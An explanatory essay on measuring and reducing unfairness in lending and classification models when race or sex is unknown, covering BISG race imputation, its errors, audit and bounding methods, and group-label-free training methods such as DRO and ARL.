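The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It turns a surname into a probability for each race, then updates the probabilities with the address. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version the agency used to check lenders. This version takes its surname figures from a census list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population, and drops applicants whose names aren't on the list. On that list 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white, so every applicant named Smith starts with that probability. The agency then updates this probability using the racial make-up of the applicant's census block group (a small neighbourhood), or of the ZIP code if the address is less precise.

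With s for the surname and g for the neighbourhood, Bayes' rule gives

P(A=a | s, g) = P(A=a | s) P(g | A=a) / Σ_b P(A=b | s) P(g | A=b).

P(g | A=a) is the share of all adults in group a, nationwide, who live in g. Suppose a country has 150 million white adults and 75 million others, and a Ms Smith lives in a block group with 300 white adults and 600 others. Her neighbourhood contains 2 of every million white adults and 8 of every million others, so her chance of being white falls from 73% to

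(0.73 × 2) / (0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 8) = 40%.

The real method does the same calculation for six racial and ethnic categories. RAND, the research organisation that developed BISG, has used a version that adds first names to estimate the race of people who enrolled through the US Health Insurance Marketplaces. About a third of applicants there skip the question about race.

The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which is often somewhat wrong. Chinese and Vietnamese Americans both count as Asian, for example, but they tend to have different surnames and may live in different cities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a proposed fix by Greengard and Gelman, who take joint counts of surname and place from state voter files.

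### Who the estimate gets wrong

Some states record voters' race, so researchers can check predictions of race against those records. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), predictions from surname and address were wrong for about 15% of voters overall: about 8% of white voters, 29% of Black voters, 30% of Hispanic voters, 36% of Asian voters and 75% of voters in the remaining category.

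First names help, but large differences remain. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested the version with first names on more than 38 million voters in six southern states. These are the shares whose likeliest race matched the one they reported:

| Self-reported race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
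| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Marriage explains much of the difference in accuracy between men and women. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the method gives her a higher probability of belonging to his group. In North Carolina, where old voter files show earlier surnames, the method correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women who shared a new surname with a partner of another race, compared with 50.6% when it used their earlier surnames. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

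Such errors don't necessarily cancel out in averages, because these women may differ from others in their group. Let m be their share of the group's women, a_m the average probability that the method gives them of belonging to the group, and a_o the same average for the group's other women. If δ is the other women's acceptance rate minus theirs, the error in the estimated rate for the group's women is

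m(1 − m)(a_o − a_m)δ / (m·a_m + (1 − m)a_o),

leaving aside women whom the method wrongly counts as members. With m at 13%, averages of 15% and 70%, and an acceptance rate 10 points higher for the women with their husbands' surnames, the estimate is 1 point too low. That would hardly matter to a lender with a 30-point gap. It can matter a lot when the true difference is small. Dasanaike found that one method for estimating group averages from these probabilities nearly doubled the gap in party registration between Asian men and women.

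### From a probability to a decision

An organisation can use these probabilities to measure a gap, train a model or decide about a person. Errors in the estimates matter most when deciding about a person. Suppose the lender with 3,000 applicants guesses each person's group from region, which is right 80% of the time, and refuses every middle saver it believes to be in group 1. This correction would bring exact parity if the guesses were all right. With these guesses, the lender refuses the same 450 people as the blind lender with a 12-point limit, including 90 from group 0. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that the American ban on using race in lending decisions also covers estimated race.

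### Measuring a gap with guessed groups

Chen and colleagues show that the obvious way to measure a gap, putting each person in their likeliest group and comparing acceptance rates, can be badly wrong. In their first example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group 1 and 30 from group 0, a poor neighbourhood has the reverse, and a lender accepts everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true acceptance rates are 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0. The estimated rates are 100% and 0%, because the method puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group 1 and everyone in the poor one in group 0.

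A better method counts each person partly in both groups. Someone with a 70% chance of being in group 1 counts as 0.7 of a member there and 0.3 of a member of group 0. In this example the weighted estimate is exactly right. In their second example, the lender favours group 0 within each neighbourhood, accepting 80% of its members and 70% of group 1 in the rich one, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. Both methods then overstate the gap. For the lender with 3,000 applicants, both understate it if region is the only clue to group:

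| Case | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts only the rich neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favours group 0 within neighbourhoods | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| The 3,000 applicants, group guessed from region | 30 points | 18 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues proved that with accurate probabilities and plenty of data, the weighted estimate of group u's acceptance rate differs from the true rate by

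−E[Cov(1{A=u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A=u),

where Z stands for the proxies and 1{A=u} is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is zero if people with the same proxies have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. Among the 3,000 applicants it isn't. In each region the lender accepts 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, which gives a covariance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 for group 1. Dividing by one half, the weighted estimate for group 1 is 9.6 points too low, and the one for group 0 is 9.6 points too high.

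The error disappears if Z includes everything the decision depends on. If the lender knew the probability of each group for every combination of savings and region, weighting would give exactly 80% and 50%. Putting everyone in the likeliest group would still give a gap of 18 points, because the likeliest group is the same as before. Such probabilities are hard to find, since the surname list and the census counts don't include applicants' savings.

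Chen and colleagues used the census tract as the only proxy for race in about 17 million American mortgage applications where applicants had reported their race. The likeliest-group method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group got fewer loans than those elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps. The true gap does not always lie between the two estimates, since both are too low for the 3,000 applicants.

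Using only confident guesses can make the estimate less accurate. When Chen and colleagues classified only people whose probability of belonging to a group was above 90%, they left out 63% of applicants, and the overstatement grew.

These errors mattered in the CFPB's analysis of car loans from Ally Bank, which relied on BISG and supported a $98 million settlement in 2013 for harm to minority borrowers. Critics argued that the method overstated the disparities, and Chen and colleagues cite two studies that found it did so on mortgage data. This makes the size of the gap at Ally uncertain, but it doesn't show that Ally treated borrowers equally. The CFPB now denies that ECOA recognises disparate-impact liability, so it probably wouldn't bring a case based on an estimated gap alone.

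### Gaps known only within bounds

An auditor in this position has two sets of records, one with decisions and proxies and the other with proxies and race, but neither links race to decisions. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that it is generally impossible to determine the exact gap in decisions between racial groups from such data, however many records the auditor has, unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decision, or the auditor makes strong assumptions. The auditor can still calculate the range of gaps that fit the data.

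Among people with proxies z, let p be the share accepted and q the share in group 1. The share who are both must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(Ŷ=1, A=1 | Z=z) ≤ min(p, q).

In the north, the lender accepts 74% of applicants and 80% belong to group 1, so between 54% and 74% of northern applicants are accepted members of group 1. In the south, the range is 0% to 20%. The regions and groups are all the same size, so group 1's acceptance rate is the sum of the two shares and could be anything from 54% to 94%. The lender accepts 65% of all applicants, so group 0's rate is 76% if group 1's is 54%, and 36% if group 1's is 94%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 22 points in favour of group 0 to 58 points in favour of group 1. Every estimate in the table's last row falls in that range, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

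Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range included both the true gap and zero, so the data couldn't establish which group fared better. They couldn't test BISG because the records had no surnames, and a better proxy would narrow the ranges. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers were informative enough to establish that a dosing algorithm recommended high doses less often to Asian patients who needed them than to other patients who did.

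A wide range is still useful to a regulator because it shows that a precise figure would depend on assumptions. The usual assumption is that race and decisions are unrelated among people with the same proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when the only proxies are surname and address.

### Counting groups without labelling people

A company can audit its own model more accurately if it has even a small sample of people who have disclosed A. The company can run the model on this sample and see how its own guesses of A go wrong among the people accepted and among those refused. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use this to estimate each group's share of the accepted and of the refused, without having to guess any individual's A correctly.

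In the simplest version, the company counts how many people it guesses to be in group 1 and corrects the count for known errors. If it guesses "group 1" for a share t of that group's real members and a share f of everyone else, then

true share = (guessed share − f) / (t − f).

Of the lender's 1,950 accepted applicants, 1,110 live in the north, or 56.9%. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the true share of group 1 is (0.569 − 0.2)/0.6 = 61.5%, which is 1,200 people. Of the 1,050 refused applicants, 390 live in the north, and the same correction gives 300 members of group 1. So the lender accepted 1,200 of the 1,500 applicants in group 1, or 80%. The same steps give 50% for group 0, a gap of 30 points. The lender can measure this gap even though its guesses are wrong for 600 of its 3,000 applicants. The correction requires knowing t and f, and both must be the same for the lender's applicants as in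 the sample.

Fabris and colleagues compared several methods on records about income, reoffending and credit card default. To imitate a changing population, they varied the make-up of the accepted or refused people being audited and left the labelled sample unchanged. These were the average errors in the estimated gap, in percentage points:

| Method | Income | Reoffending | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
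| Likeliest group | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Weighting by probability | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Weighting, corrected for known errors | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| Repeated updating | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

Repeated updating estimates the group shares, adjusts each person's probabilities to match, and repeats these steps until the shares and probabilities stop changing. Its errors are still large on two of the datasets, partly because the test was severe, varying some groups' share of the accepted or refused people from 0% to 100%.

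When the audited population matched the sample, plain weighting was usually off by only 1 to 3 points, but so was assuming that the group shares in the sample still held. A company with a stable population and a representative sample therefore gains little from the more elaborate methods.

### Training on guesses

Guessed groups can also take the place of A in training. Suppose that among people in the same true group, the guess Â is unrelated to the decision. Then

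gap between guessed groups = true gap × (P(A=1 | Â=1) − P(A=1 | Â=0)).

For the lender, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a true gap of 30 points appears as 18 points between the guessed groups. A developer who wants a true gap of at most 12 points can train with a limit of 7.2 points between the guessed groups. Noise-tolerant methods like this need an estimate of the error rates and assume that the errors stay unrelated to the *new* model's decisions.

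That second assumption fails easily. If the model receives region as an input and the guess is also based on region, training can satisfy the constraint by acting on region directly. The way to accept equal shares of northerners and southerners that loses the least accuracy is to refuse 270 of the 450 middle savers in the north. The guessed groups are then accepted at equal rates, but the true acceptance rates are 65.6% for group 1 and 46.4% for group 0, so 19 points of the gap remain. Keeping the guess's inputs out of the model helps, although other features may still be related to them.

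A more cautious developer can require the limit to hold for every assignment of true groups that fits what is known about the guesses. This needs no assumption about how the errors arise, but when the range of possible gaps is as wide as −22 to 58 points, the developer may have to change many of the model's decisions to rule out gaps that probably don't exist.

The same problem affects corrections after training. If the lender applies Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method to yes-or-no decisions, using region in place of the real group, it keeps 90% of its acceptances in the north and overturns 16% of its refusals in the south. This equalizes error rates between regions, but gaps remain between the real groups. The gap in true positive rates falls from 21 percentage points to 12, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 26 to 15.

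*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* identifies conditions under which a correction based on an imperfect attribute is guaranteed to reduce bias. One important condition is that, among people with the same group and outcome, errors in the attribute are independent of the original decision. The lender meets this condition because region is unrelated to savings within each group. In the paper's experiments, the imperfect attribute usually didn't make the corrected classifier less accurate.

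*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) is similarly encouraging. It compares six correction methods on three datasets, two with simulated errors in the attribute and one in which neural networks inferred the attributes of social media users. With reasonably accurate estimates, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected model and had similar accuracy. The method least sensitive to errors in the attribute changes the features themselves until their distributions match across groups.

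### Missing labels and wrong labels

A developer who knows the sensitive attribute for only some people must either guess it for the rest or leave it blank. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test that bears on this choice. Its method divides a neural network's internal representation into one part used for prediction and another that collects information about the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained the network to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were labelled "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute, and either deleted or flipped some of the gender labels at random. Without any correction, the gap in positive predictions between genders was 52.8 points.

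| Share of labels affected | Gap with labels missing | Gap with labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | not tested |

The method kept most of its improvement when 30% of the labels were missing but lost all of it when 30% were flipped. It does not account for wrong labels. Flipping 30% at random would still leave about 40% of the difference between the groups visible in the data, so a noise-tolerant method could probably have kept part of the improvement.

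For training, a missing label may be better than a doubtful guess. But the researchers deleted labels at random, whereas BISG's estimates are uncertain for particular kinds of people, such as Black applicants with common surnames in mixed neighbourhoods. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) found that turning race probabilities into yes-or-no labels identified only about 30% to 50% of Black voters, even though the probabilities were fairly accurate on average. If a developer kept only the confident cases, most of the Black people in the training data would come from segregated neighbourhoods.

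### The objection to inferring race at all

Many people would object to a bank guessing their race from their name, even if the bank meant well. The Urban Institute warns in *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) that filling gaps in data this way can do as much harm as leaving them, or more. The guesses can be wrong, and a method designed for one purpose can be reused for another. Fabris and colleagues point out that researchers designed BISG to estimate health care disparities across whole populations, but it was later used to identify individual borrowers who might be owed money from settlements with car lenders. A misclassified borrower could then miss a payment they were owed or receive one they weren't.

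They reply that measuring a gap requires only group totals. In some of their tests, a method estimated group shares accurately even though the underlying classifier was worse than chance at identifying individuals. This is a good answer to the claim that an audit needs a reliable label for every customer, but a weaker one to privacy concerns, because these methods still start from a guess or a probability for each person, which a company could keep. Repeated updating often made these individual guesses more accurate as well. The reply also doesn't help a company that wants to apply separate thresholds, which requires a guess about each applicant.

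### Keeping the attribute away from the lender

People could instead disclose A to someone other than the organisation that decides about them. Fabris and colleagues describe two such proposals. Veale and Binns suggested in 2017 that people give A to a trusted third party, and Kilbertus and colleagues suggested in 2018 that they share it in encrypted form.

The lender can send a list of its decisions to a third party that holds A and get back the acceptance rate of each group. The third party could also help train a model that doesn't take A as an input. Applicants have to trust the third party, and it has to be careful about which questions it answers. If the lender asks how many of 100 applicants belong to group 1 and then asks again with one person left out, the difference reveals that person's group. One defence is differential privacy, the addition of random noise that Jagielski and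 colleagues used.

With encryption, no single party needs to know A. In a simple version, each applicant picks a random number r, sends r to the lender and sends A − r to a regulator. Both work with remainders after division by a large number, so neither can learn anything about A from the number it receives. The lender adds up its numbers for everyone it accepted, and the regulator does the same for those people. Adding the two totals gives the number of accepted applicants in group 1, which would be 1,200 for the lender's 3,000 applicants. Training a model this way takes many more steps, and *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* notes that Kilbertus and colleagues' approach is hard to use in practice because all the users have to be online at the same time.

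Both arrangements replace guesses with people's own answers, so they avoid the errors of BISG. They still depend on who chooses to answer. An applicant who won't tell a bank her race may be no more willing to tell a regulator. If accepted applicants are more likely to reply, the measured acceptance rate will be biased, and encryption can't correct that.

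## Learning with no group labels at all

If nobody holds A, not even a third party, then nobody can compute either group's acceptance rate, and a developer has no gap to measure or limit. Most methods for this situation pursue a different goal, which is to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They look for the model h that achieves

min_h max_a L_a(h),

where L_a(h) is the average loss in group a. This goal, max-min fairness, takes its inspiration from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. It permits gaps. If a speech recogniser gets 5% of native speakers' words wrong and 20% of other people's, getting 20% of everyone's words wrong would close the gap but wouldn't be any better by this standard. Max-min fairness therefore never rewards levelling down for its own sake.

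### Guarding every group above a minimum size

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, protect unknown groups with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer only has to state α, the smallest share of the population that a group might have. Training then gives each person i a weight w_i, with an average of 1, and looks for the weights that make the current model look worst:

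worst-case loss = max over w of the average of w_i ℓ_i, subject to: average of (w_i − 1)² ≤ r,

where ℓ_i is the loss on person i and r = (1/α − 1)². Singling out a group of share α means giving its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else a weight of 0. The limit r is loose enough to allow this for every group of at least that size, so no such group can have an average loss above the worst-case loss. The developer then trains the model to make the worst-case loss as low as possible.

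The worst weights follow a simple pattern. Everyone whose loss is below some cut-off κ gets no weight, and everyone else gets a weight proportional to ℓ_i − κ. Suppose α is one third, which makes r equal to 4, and the current model has these losses:

| Share of people | Loss | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6.67 | 67% |

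Here κ is 0.4, the average loss is 0.32, and the worst-case loss is 0.70. The next round of training gives no weight to the 70% of people whom the model already predicts well. It weights only the other 30%, with the highest weights on the worst-predicted tenth. The weights change as the losses change.

The worst-case loss is a conservative bound, since even the third of the population with the highest losses has an average loss of only 0.56. Part of the difference comes from the choice of r. Setting r to 1/α − 1 would still cover every group of share α and would give a bound of 0.60 here. The rest comes from allowing weights that don't correspond to any group.

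Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly worried about models that companies retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next model learns from fewer of them and works even worse. In a simulation with two groups that started out equal in size and accuracy, ordinary training usually became unstable after about 300 rounds, and one group's accuracy collapsed. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

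Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African American and standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets with its help and rated it, giving 1,000 responses. The researchers used the ratings to simulate how the user population would develop. DRO raised median satisfaction among users assigned African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The workers were assigned a dialect, so the experiment measures how well the system handles each dialect rather than how its speakers would respond.

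Autocomplete is a nearly ideal use for DRO, because everyone wants accurate suggestions. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for classifiers that decide on loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Finding regions of high error

DRO can raise the weight of any badly predicted people, even if they have nothing in common. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give extra weight only to people whom a second model can pick out from their features and outcomes. They reason that membership of a badly served group is often correlated with these, as race is with postcode.

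In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the first model, h, predicts the outcome, and the second, the adversary f, gives each training record a value between 0 and 1. The two models train in turn on

min over h, max over f of Σ λ(x_i,y_i) ℓ(h(x_i),y_i), where λ(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n f(x_i,y_i) / Σ_j f(x_j,y_j).

The adversary is trained to put high weights where h has high losses, and h then improves there. Every weight is at least 1, so no record drops out of training. The adversary needs the true outcomes, but only during training. A simple linear adversary worked best in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. A more flexible one can pick out narrower regions, but it can also learn to single out individual outliers, which is the same weakness DRO has.

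They tested ARL on three public datasets, using race and sex only to evaluate the results. The table shows how well each method ranked people in the worst-served group, measured as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For DRO and for reweighting with group labels, the table gives the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL | Reweighting with labels |
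|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.7% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Law school admission | 79.0% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.4% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

ARL did about a percentage point better than ordinary training on two datasets and slightly worse on COMPAS. It also beat the method that uses group labels on the same two datasets. This is a weak test of what labels can achieve, because that method only gives more weight to smaller groups, or to smaller combinations of group and outcome, and doesn't aim to help the worst-served group.

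Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL failed on COMPAS because the groups there are hard to identify and the outcomes are unreliable. A linear model given the features and outcomes predicted race correctly 61% of the time on COMPAS, compared with 90% on the income data and 94% on the law school data. These figures are hard to compare without the group sizes, since guessing "white" for everyone is already right most of the time in a mostly white dataset. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) called the lack of a clear explanation critically important, because COMPAS is a standard benchmark.

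Some of ARL's benefit may come from balancing the two outcomes rather than from finding groups. In the income data, where only 23% of people earn above the threshold, ARL gave high weights to all the high earners, including those the model already classified correctly.

Chakrabarti (2023), in *SURE*, replaces the adversary with a search for "boxes", such as people under 25 with a certain type of criminal charge. For each interval of a feature, the algorithm compares the share p_× of all misclassified people who fall in it with the share p_✓ of all correctly classified people who do. It treats the interval as high-risk only if

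p_× − p_✓ ≥ 2 √( p_×(1 − p_×)/n_× + p_✓(1 − p_✓)/n_✓ ),

where n_× and n_✓ are the numbers of misclassified and correctly classified people. The right-hand side is roughly the largest difference one would expect from chance. The algorithm picks the feature with the clearest excess of errors, repeats the search among people inside that interval, and combines the intervals into a box. It then raises the weight of everyone in the box, including people whom the model gets right, so that the model can learn the pattern that holds there. If no interval passes the test, it leaves the weights unchanged.

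In simulations with small subgroups hidden in a large, noisy population, 91% of the misclassified people in a typical box came from one subgroup. SURE usually beat ARL, whose linear adversary did poorly when several subgroups lay in different directions. It also achieved higher worst-group accuracy than ARL on the same three real datasets. However, Chakrabarti left race, sex and age among the input features and only withheld the fact that they were sensitive. Some of the boxes on COMPAS were defined by just "age under 25" or "sex is female". These results apply to a developer who has the attributes but doesn't know which ones matter, and they are little evidence of how SURE would perform without the attributes.

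### Errors, groups and bad luck

All three methods target errors, but the lender's 30-point gap doesn't come from avoidable errors. Its rule is wrong about 23% of group 1 and 29% of group 0, so a max-min method would try to lower group 0's error rate. But the rule already makes the most accurate decision for every combination of savings, region and group, so no other rule could bring that rate below 29%. Even a perfect max-min method would therefore leave the acceptance rates at 80% and 50%. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that improving the worst case doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups. They see more promise for these methods where a model performs poorly for people at the intersection of several attributes, such as gender and nationality, whom a developer might not have thought to check.

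The region with the most errors may also have nothing to do with the sensitive attribute. The lender is wrong about 40% of middle savers, its highest error rate. They account for 46% of its errors and 24% of its correct decisions, a difference that easily passes SURE's test. But half of them belong to group 1 and half to group 0, and giving them extra weight would not make their repayment more predictable.

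DRO also gives extra weight to people whose outcomes were unlikely. Suppose the lender trains with log loss, sets α to one half, and starts from the correct probabilities. DRO gives high savers who defaulted 4.6 times the normal weight, because their outcomes were the least likely, and low savers who repaid 2.4 times. Of the 105 high savers who defaulted, 75 belong to group 1, which the lender already serves better. Group 0's share of the total weight rises only from 50% to 54%.

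If the loss counts mistakes, the best classifier under DRO is still the one with the fewest errors overall. The worst-case weights fall on the misclassified people, whatever their group, so the bound depends only on the overall error rate. For the lender, the bound is 70%, far above group 0's actual error rate of 29%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose for this kind of loss.

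Wrong labels are a bigger problem than bad luck, because a model that fits them gets worse. Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped some of the recorded outcomes in the income data and measured how well the models ranked women. Both DRO and ARL got worse as the share of wrong outcomes grew. They performed about equally well up to 20%, the minimum group size set for DRO, but beyond that DRO's performance fell much further. SURE's significance test gives some protection against random errors, but not against systematic ones. If the police are quicker to arrest one group, the wrong outcomes form a coherent region, and a method that fits them better will reproduce the bias. In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) also criticise existing robust methods for giving too much influence to outliers and overly pessimistic scenarios,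 and propose a different way to choose which distributions to guard against.

A guarantee for groups that an algorithm forms itself applies to a real group only if the two are similar. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, whose method learns its own groups, proves a limit on how much worse the method can do than models trained on the true groups. The limit depends on how far the learned groups differ from the true ones, which a developer without A can't measure.

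The developer also can't check the result without group labels. If the worst-case loss falls, the developer knows that the model is doing better on its hardest cases, but not who those people are. Lahoti and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and it applies to every method of this kind.

### Fourteen classifiers on four datasets

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared methods given exact, noisy or no group labels on the same data. They used sex as the sensitive attribute and four prediction tasks: public health insurance coverage among low-income Californians, employment among Californians, law school admission, and hospital readmission among diabetes patients. They trained and tested each of 14 classifiers ten times, using 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. They then repeated the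 experiment with the recorded sex flipped at random for 10% to 90% of people, but still measured fairness using the true sex.

Their fairness measure was the average of two differences between women and men:

½ [(FPR_women − FPR_men) + (TPR_women − TPR_men)],

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. For the lender's two groups, the same formula gives about −23 points. A value of zero is weaker evidence of equalized odds than it sounds, because the two differences can cancel out. A classifier whose true positive rate is 10 points lower for women and whose false positive rate is 10 points higher also scores zero, although it is worse for women in both respects.

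| Type of classifier | Number tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, with sex as an input | 2 | Accurate, and in some cases nearly fair on the law school and diabetes data, but fairness changed with noise on every dataset except law school |
| Methods that assume exact labels | 7 | Two did well throughout, two post-processing methods were the least fair, and one was inaccurate |
| Noise-tolerant methods | 3 | One did well throughout, and two had poor accuracy |
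| No labels | 2 | ARL did well overall, while DRO was inaccurate on two datasets |

Two of the methods that assume exact labels did well: the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, and a simple reweighting of each combination of sex and outcome. Both stayed fair even when much of the recorded sex was wrong, and did better than two of the three methods designed to handle such errors. ARL was about as fair as the methods that use labels on three of the four datasets. Ghosh and colleagues looked for an obvious proxy for sex that ARL might have used and didn't find one.

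This is encouraging for developers without group labels, but ARL didn't work equally well on every dataset. Without noise, its fairness varied from run to run on the insurance data, and it didn't achieve equal odds on the employment data. It was stable and fair on the law school and diabetes data, but there was little to correct there, since some classifiers with no correction were also nearly fair.

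The study also lacks a baseline classifier that omits sex but has no other fairness correction. Both uncorrected models took sex as an input, so ARL's advantage over them might come partly from not using it. The noise results support this possibility. When half the entries are flipped at random, the recorded sex contains no information about the real one, so a constraint based on it can't specifically help women. Methods that still came close to equal odds must have done so for another reason.

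Developers need demographic data to find out whether ARL works for a particular task, and they need it again after deployment because the population may change. Ghosh and colleagues don't conclude that developers can do without it.

### Whether later studies agree

In later image classification results, methods without group labels can do much worse than methods with them. Researchers often test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model that relies on the background fails on the exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 73.1% accuracy in the worst group for a version of DRO without group labels, with a margin of about 7 points. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 91.4% for Group DRO, which knows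 the groups and trains on the worst one. The figures come from different experiments, but differences in set-up probably don't explain the whole 18-point gap. However, group labels are unusually valuable on Waterbirds because its designers built the misleading background into the data.

Group labels hardly affected worst-group accuracy on photographs of celebrities. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.9% for training on randomly altered copies of the images, and 83.5% for Group DRO, which uses group labels. A method without labels could therefore match Group DRO here without improving on ordinary training. Labels did help with equalized odds. A method that directly penalises the gap scored 94 on the benchmark's scale, where higher appears to mean fairer, compared with 82 for ordinary training, though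 its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.2%. How much a developer loses by not having labels therefore depends on whether the aim is to help the worst-served group or to close a gap.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, try to close gaps between groups without group labels. They work with networks of people, such as social networks, and use the gradient for each misclassified person, which describes how the model would have to change to reduce that error. In seven artificial datasets, the difference in average gradient between the two groups rose almost in step with the demographic parity gap. They therefore propose estimating bias from the distance between peaks in the distribution of gradients, which doesn't require group labels, and using the gradients to reweight training. They report better results than competing methods in most cases. But although the two groups'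 gradients barely overlapped in one real dataset, German, they overlapped completely in another, Pokec-z, so they couldn't be used to distinguish the groups there. A developer without group labels couldn't tell whether the gradients separated the groups in their own dataset.

Many published results "without group labels" still depend on those labels for choosing a method's settings, such as α in DRO. Researchers often choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even those designed to work without it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes methods tuned with and without group labels. JTT gives extra weight to people whom a first model misclassifies,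 and the researchers tuned it on the accuracy of the true worst group. GEORGE sorts people into clusters and chooses its final model by the worst cluster's accuracy, so it never uses real group labels. Only results like GEORGE's apply to a developer who has no group labels. Lahoti and colleagues' results for ARL also qualify, since they chose its settings by overall performance.

This dependence helps a developer who can get a few labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a method that guesses the groups in its training data and adjusts itself to reduce the worst group's loss on a validation set. Its guesses were often wrong, but worst-group accuracy on the validation set was much less affected. A lender that persuaded a few hundred representative applicants to disclose A might therefore gain more by using those labels to choose between models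 than by trying to guess everyone else's group.

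## Whether it is wrong to use the attribute

To reach demographic parity using the attribute, the lender gives different answers to applicants who are alike except for their group. Not using the attribute avoids this but lowers accuracy by about 3 more points. Many people would gladly accept that loss, because they think it is wrong to sort applicants by race or sex, whatever it achieves.

### The case for blindness

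The usual argument for leaving the attribute out goes like this:

1. An organisation should judge people as individuals.
2. Nobody chooses their race or sex, and neither is a matter of merit.
3. So two people who are alike in every other way deserve the same decision.

Judging people as individuals, if taken literally, would rule out all prediction. The lender gives a high saver a 90% chance of repaying because 90% of other high savers repaid. Hinsch points out in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that statistical discrimination needn't involve prejudice or false beliefs, and that employers have a legitimate interest in features that help them predict how candidates will perform.

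A defender of blindness can't fully justify using savings but not race by arguing that applicants saved the money themselves but were born with their race. Nobody chooses their age or their parents' wealth either, yet lenders consider both, the second indirectly through savings. Discrimination law also protects religion, even though people can change it. Merit doesn't explain much outside competitions, since a hospital deciding whom to screen for cancer isn't rewarding anyone.

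A more plausible reason to single out race and sex is that employers, lenders and governments have used them for centuries to keep some people below others. But this reason is about the standing of groups, so it isn't obviously a reason to condemn a use of race that helps the group with lower standing. Someone who condemns every use has to claim that sorting people by race is demeaning whatever the purpose.

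The conclusion that people with the same features deserve the same decision also assumes that those features mean the same thing in both groups. This is true for the lender, who learns nothing from a middle saver's group beyond what he already knows from her savings, so the argument for blindness is most persuasive in this case.

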